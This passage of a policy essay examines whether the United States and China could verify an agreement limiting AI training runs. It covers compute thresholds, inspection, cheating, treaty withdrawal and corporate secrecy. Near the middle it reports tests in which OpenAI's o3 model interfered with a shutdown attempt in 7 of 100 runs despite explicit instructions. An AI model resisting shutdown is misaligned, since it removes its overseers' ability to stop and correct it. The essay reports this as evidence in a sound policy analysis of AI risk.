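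Aarne and Petrie also suggest that the laggard could offer concessions. In the example with a racing cost of 4 and a disclosure loss of 1, the leader needs at least 3 more to make joining worthwhile, and the laggard could give up almost 9 and still prefer the agreement. That leaves plenty of room for a bargain on trade, territory or security. The difficulty is trust, much as it was with cash payments to a laggard. A laggard that concedes gradually may stop once the leader has lost its advantage, while a leader that receives the concessions in advance may keep them and race.

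The lead may also not last as long as the leader thinks. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind gets about four-fifths of its initial progress by learning from the leader, so the leader's discoveries help its rival keep up. A leader that doubted it could stay ahead would see its odds as closer to the even odds of the original game. But a lead of a few months could still be decisive if AI began to improve itself quickly, so this reply depends on a forecast about AI progress that the two governments may not share.

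The terms of the agreement can also protect the lead. A freeze would keep each state roughly where it was, while a common ceiling on training runs lets the laggard catch up until it reaches the same ceiling. MIRI's draft treaty acknowledges that it would cede the American technological lead. Roussel and colleagues find that a clear leader has more reason to pause, but this depends on the leader remaining likely to win after pausing.

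But protecting the lead makes the agreement worth less to the laggard and gives it more reason to cheat. In Gan's model, each country keeps the share of power it would expect to win in an open race. If the shares are equal, the two countries can sustain the pause until month 18.9. That limit falls to month 10.8 if the leader's share is 55%, and to month 2.9 if it is 60%.

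## Whether the United States and China would accept it

These models use invented payoffs, so they cannot show how much either government values its lead or its secrets. The two governments' statements and actions are better evidence. In 2026 they began formal talks on AI and agreed to warn each other about serious incidents, but their announcements included no limit on training and no way to verify one.

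### What the two governments have agreed

The talks grew out of a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit, while Washington initially issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The two sides described the dialogue's purpose differently. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wanted to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", the newsletter AI Safety in China reports. That aim would not require either state to limit its own training. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

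In September, negotiators proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). A few days later in Washington, Trump and Xi approved a communication channel for such incidents. The White House's text also set up a dialogue on "risks and benefits" (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). China's State Council used almost the same words, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The main difference is that the American version refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

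Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also depends on each state reporting its own accidents, so it would not expose a secret training run. It could still help a later verification system, because faulty equipment can look like cheating, and officials who already talk to each other could ask about it before making an accusation.

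Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control.

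BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement on guardrails, but the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention one. The dispute over AI chips also continued. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on chip exports among the problems that analysts thought could strain relations after the summit.

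### What each government seems to want

When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks of AI became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* treats this as an assurance dilemma, in which two rivals might both benefit from an agreement but neither can be sure that the other will keep it, a problem that verification is meant to solve.

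Other American statements raise a problem that verification cannot solve. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent said the same month that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A government that thinks this way is like the leader in the simple game, which stayed out even when verification revealed nothing.

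China has shown more interest in international rules. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, presented a plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic risks in February 2026. But China may support international rules and still refuse to let American equipment into its data centres, and Xi did not say in Shenzhen that it would allow this.

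Chinese experts also object to how American institutions judge safety. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong complains that decisions about Anthropic's Mythos model relied mainly on American standards for American products, and that outsiders could not easily tell who had assessed the model. If officials in Beijing share this view, they will probably want to help design the instruments as well as inspect them. Cankaya's sealed room, in which each state supplies its own computer, would meet part of that demand.

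American export controls give China another reason to be secretive. An accurate register of Chinese chips would show Washington how many restricted ones had reached the country, and serial numbers might help investigators trace the smugglers. The United States could promise not to use the register this way, but China would have little reason to believe it. Khrushchev similarly doubted Harriman's assurance that inspectors would not spy. China could therefore lose a lot by disclosing even a list of its chips while the controls remain in force.

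Britain is trying to get a wider group of countries to agree on principles. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Xi has already endorsed human control in similar terms, so China might accept that principle easily. Independent checks would be more contentious, because governments would have to decide who carries them out and what the inspectors may see.

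### A proposal from Chinese and Western researchers

Five days after the Shenzhen summit, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by twelve researchers from China and Western countries. The paper draws on past cooperation to explore what the United States and China could do together on verification and where the limits lie. It also examines how governments could turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. "AI must remain under human control" is too vague to verify, but a claim that a data centre performed no undeclared training run above 10²⁵ FLOP in the past three months is specific enough.

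Shih and colleagues regard oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary, and note that the methods vary in maturity. Finding arrangements that both the United States and China could accept would take more research, testing, and work with public authorities and companies. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification technology that both would trust.

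The paper commits neither government to anything, but it is valuable because researchers from both countries worked on the problem together. Officials in either country might suspect that an instrument developed only by the other was a spying device. Joint research would let experts on each side look for hidden functions before their governments had to decide, though it would not establish whether the governments wanted a limit.

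### How much inspection MIRI's draft would require

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, shows how much more a state might have to disclose under an ambitious agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The two countries would be the first members of its governing council. The draft divides training runs into three groups.

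| Size of training run | Rule | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | 42 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 2.9 days |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | No upper limit |

The times assume 40% utilisation, as in the earlier examples. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 40 times as much computation as the draft would allow. A large data centre could exceed the limit within a few days, so inspectors could not rely on occasional visits or monthly totals.

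The draft would also prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At the same utilisation, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a single small cluster poses little threat to the main limit. But it would pass 10²² FLOP, above which a run requires approval, in 18 days. Somebody could therefore carry out such a run on unmonitored chips, and the coalition would have to rely on informants or other intelligence to find out.

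Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities, because MIRI's researchers think reliable checks probably require it. The researchers hope tamper-resistant features inside chips will later reduce the need for intrusive visits. The coalition would look for hidden chips by combining sales records and electricity data with intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

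The limits on research would expose more. Inspectors would check that permitted runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP used only approved methods, possibly from a fixed list, since an unfamiliar algorithm could indicate forbidden research. To do this, they would need to know more than the total compute used. Governments would also interview researchers, which is practical because MIRI's team estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The interviews could still worry a government concerned about espionage, because a list of those people and regular conversations with them would be extremely valuable to a rival.

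MIRI's researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and propose introducing it in stages. They justify its strict terms by arguing that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. A government that accepted this argument might admit inspectors despite the risk to its secrets, but one that saw AI mainly as a source of economic and military power would probably prefer an AI race to the draft agreement.

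An agreement like Daley's, which requires notice of very large training runs, would be much less demanding for both states. Its higher threshold would make small hidden sites less important, and its inspectors would not need to judge whether an algorithm was new. But it would do less to prevent superintelligence, because research could continue.

### The argument that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg, writing in the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, oppose even a modest agreement. They believe China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party could ensure that Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in the most advanced models and the hardware that runs them, so it would gain if a treaty slowed everyone else.

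They point to the Soviet Union's violations of arms control treaties and to Germany's rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles. They also cite Anthropic's November 2025 report that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude Code software to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. China had proposed its organisation for global AI governance a few months earlier.

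The difference between the two legal systems is a good reason not to rely on declarations, but it is a weaker argument against taps, power sensors and re-execution, which test what chips have done without relying on a Chinese court or company to report it. The Versailles example is harder to answer. Other governments knew that Germany was breaking the treaty but did little about it. In the terms of the simple game, the detection probability was high but the penalty was close to zero, and better detection does not deter violations if nobody responds to them.

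Dodge and Hochberg also argue that governments make a category error when they treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count. The same model can write a legal brief and then help with a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment. They conclude that computing time, model weights and engineering talent are not suited to inspections or ceilings.

They are right about rules on how states use AI. A limit on training is different, because the number of operations needed to train a model does not depend on what it later writes. Their own policy also requires the United States to track chips. They want strict export controls on hardware, software and cloud services, including chips already sold. Such controls in effect cap China's computing power without its agreement.

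The leaks they describe would affect either policy. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. Because chips can be used remotely, counting those on each state's territory would not be enough for a compute agreement. If a Chinese laboratory trained a model in a Malaysian data centre, the run would be missing from China's total unless the parties also recorded who had used the chips.

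Under export controls alone, China has a strong incentive to help its companies evade them. An agreement would at least give the United States a declaration from China and some access to verify it. But China would still have an incentive to hide some chips, and inspectors cannot yet rule out concealed sites holding tens of thousands of them.

Dodge and Hochberg prefer to deny China advanced technology while the United States develops AI as quickly as possible. They cite estimates that American and allied advantages in the chip industry could last five to ten years. This policy does not depend on China's honesty, but it does not address accidents caused by the leading country's own AI systems, a danger Dodge and Hochberg discuss. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with an attempt to shut it down in 7 of 100 runs, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown.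 If the danger of losing control of AI grows with its capability, being ahead of China would not protect the United States from it.

### Treaties that states leave or secretly break

The R Street Institute, another American think tank, supports talks with China but opposes binding limits. Its *AI Dialogue with China* compares an AI agreement with two treaties that failed in different ways.

R Street fears that a state could use an AI agreement as Japan used the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, by preparing to leave while its rival continued to comply. The treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships. Japan withdrew from the treaty system in 1934 and began building without limits, after the other members had spent years planning their navies around the rules.

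Withdrawal is a serious problem, and better monitoring would only partly solve it, since Japan left the naval treaties openly. However, a limit on training would leave a state its chips, so a state with enough data centres could start a large training run soon after its rival withdrew, whereas a navy with too few battleships needed years to catch up. The state would be further behind if its rival had done secret research or built more data centres during the agreement. A notice period and a limit on new construction would reduce the advantage of sudden withdrawal, but they would also make the agreement more demanding.

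R Street's other example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. Other members restricted their own programmes without knowing that the Soviet Union had not. This is strong evidence against trusting a signature, but not against verification, because the convention did not provide for routine inspections.

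A secret AI programme might be easier to find than a biological laboratory because large training runs need a lot of chips and electricity. How much easier depends on the limit. At the earlier rates, a concealed site with 1,000 H100s, which is hard to spot by satellite, would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. It would need 100,000 chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time. A strict limit therefore does more to prevent dangerous models but is more vulnerable to the kind of cheating that R Street fears.

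R Street also argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, since a model's parameter count does not reliably show how capable it is. A compute agreement would instead count training operations, which are somewhat more informative. Tonnage was also an imperfect measure, because two ships of the same size could carry different guns and armour. But a limit on training operations would go out of date much faster than a tonnage limit, because better algorithms can, within a year or two, change what a given amount of computation achieves.

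R Street also complains that China sent diplomats rather than technical experts to talks with the Biden administration, and that Bessent's Treasury Department has no expertise in AI safety. This complaint is easier to address, because governments could add engineers to their delegations. R Street would still want the talks to stop at crisis communication and voluntary norms, because it believes any binding limit on American companies would help other countries catch up.

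### Objections that confidentiality could answer

Some of these objections concern what inspectors would see, so hiding the contents of the computation could answer them. Others would remain even if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying.

| Objection | How far confidentiality could answer it |
|---|---|
| Inspectors would learn about models, code or military projects | Mostly, if both states trust the equipment |
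| A dishonest state would learn more from inspections than an honest one | Partly, because compute totals still reveal something |
| Proprietary models make verification impossible | Mostly for a limit on scale, but less for rules on research or use |
| China would train models on hidden chips | Not at all |
| Governments would discover cheating and do nothing | Not at all |
| A state could withdraw after learning its rival's secrets | Partly, because it would have fewer secrets to take with it |
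| Better algorithms would make the limit obsolete | Not at all |
| A limit would cost the United States its lead | Not at all |

Confidentiality can also help indirectly, because a state that does not fear for its secrets may allow more sensors and more frequent checks, which would make cheating on known chips harder. The state might even let inspectors visit more suspected sites if they could carry only a simple instrument.

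Acceptance would also depend on what an agreement covers. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices to face severe political difficulties. A limit on data-centre training could exclude drones and missiles, but defence ministries would still care about it because it would affect the models that armed forces hope to use in them.

### The companies that own the secrets

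Private companies own many of the AI models and data centres that verification would cover. If a rival stole a laboratory's training methods, the laboratory would bear much of the loss, while everyone would share the benefits of restraint. The laboratory's executives might therefore oppose an agreement that their government favoured. Game-theoretic analyses usually leave out this conflict because they treat a state as a single player.

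The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026 and signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Research on verification would support this effort, because a government cannot credibly promise to control the pace of development unless others can check that it is doing so. The letter expresses the signatories' own views and does not commit their employers to disclose anything.

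In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Amodei opposes a general pause, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes that American law require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside leading laboratories and let the government block dangerous training runs. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

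Auditors could not verify the waiting period from a compute total because, as Lifland pointed out, they would have to know which model was running. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists this among the claims that verification tools might check, along with whether training follows agreed code and data. Amodo, which builds such tools, says it needs companies and governments to decide which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim.

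Amodei's proposals would give evaluators considerable access, but under American law. A company that accepted them might still refuse to let Chinese computers process its weights in a sealed room, or its own government might forbid it. Dodge and Hochberg report that in June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, though it was unclear exactly what the order covered. An agreement that brought foreign equipment into contact with such models would probably need an exemption.

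Domestic rules could still help prepare for an international agreement. The US government cannot declare its companies' training runs to China unless the companies first report them to the government. Laws requiring such reports would also show whether auditors can classify the work correctly and protect trade secrets. But these laws face opposition in Washington. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Trump adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to control.

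### How much verification is enough

Even if companies cooperated, each government would have to decide whether the remaining risk of cheating was acceptable. Nancy Gallagher's history of the nuclear test-ban debates, *The Politics of Verification* (1999), treats this as a political question. Scientists can estimate the chance that a system will detect a violation, but they cannot decide how large a violation must be to matter or how much risk a country should accept.

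The Nixon administration wanted "adequate" verification of the SALT agreements, while the Reagan administration demanded "effective" verification, which it presented as stricter. Both standards required the United States to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond, but people could still disagree about which violations were significant and how long a response would take.

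The same would be true of AI. Suppose intelligence agencies report that China could be hiding up to 10,000 H100s, enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. An American official who considers any secret run above 10²⁵ FLOP dangerous would call the verification inadequate. One who worries only about a secret rival to Grok 4 might call it adequate, since the hidden chips could do only about 7% of the computation needed to train one in that time. Both officials have the same evidence, and a more precise sensor in a declared data centre would not settle their disagreement.

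Some disputes about verification may be disputes about the agreement itself. Opponents can demand more certainty than any system could provide, and supporters can play down the gaps. The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections was similar, because the numbers reflected different views of the risks of Soviet cheating and American spying. Such arguments matter greatly in the United States because ratifying a treaty requires the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 opponents can block it if all 100 vote.

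Political leaders can also decide that a risk is worth taking, as members of the Politburo did when they accepted the inspections that Marshal Akhromeyev opposed in 1986. A serious AI accident could change opinions quickly, but verification equipment would not be ready unless engineers had already built and tested it. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* therefore recommends that governments start with an incomplete verification system. They could establish the legal powers and precedents for inspections first, then close the gaps quickly once they had the political will.
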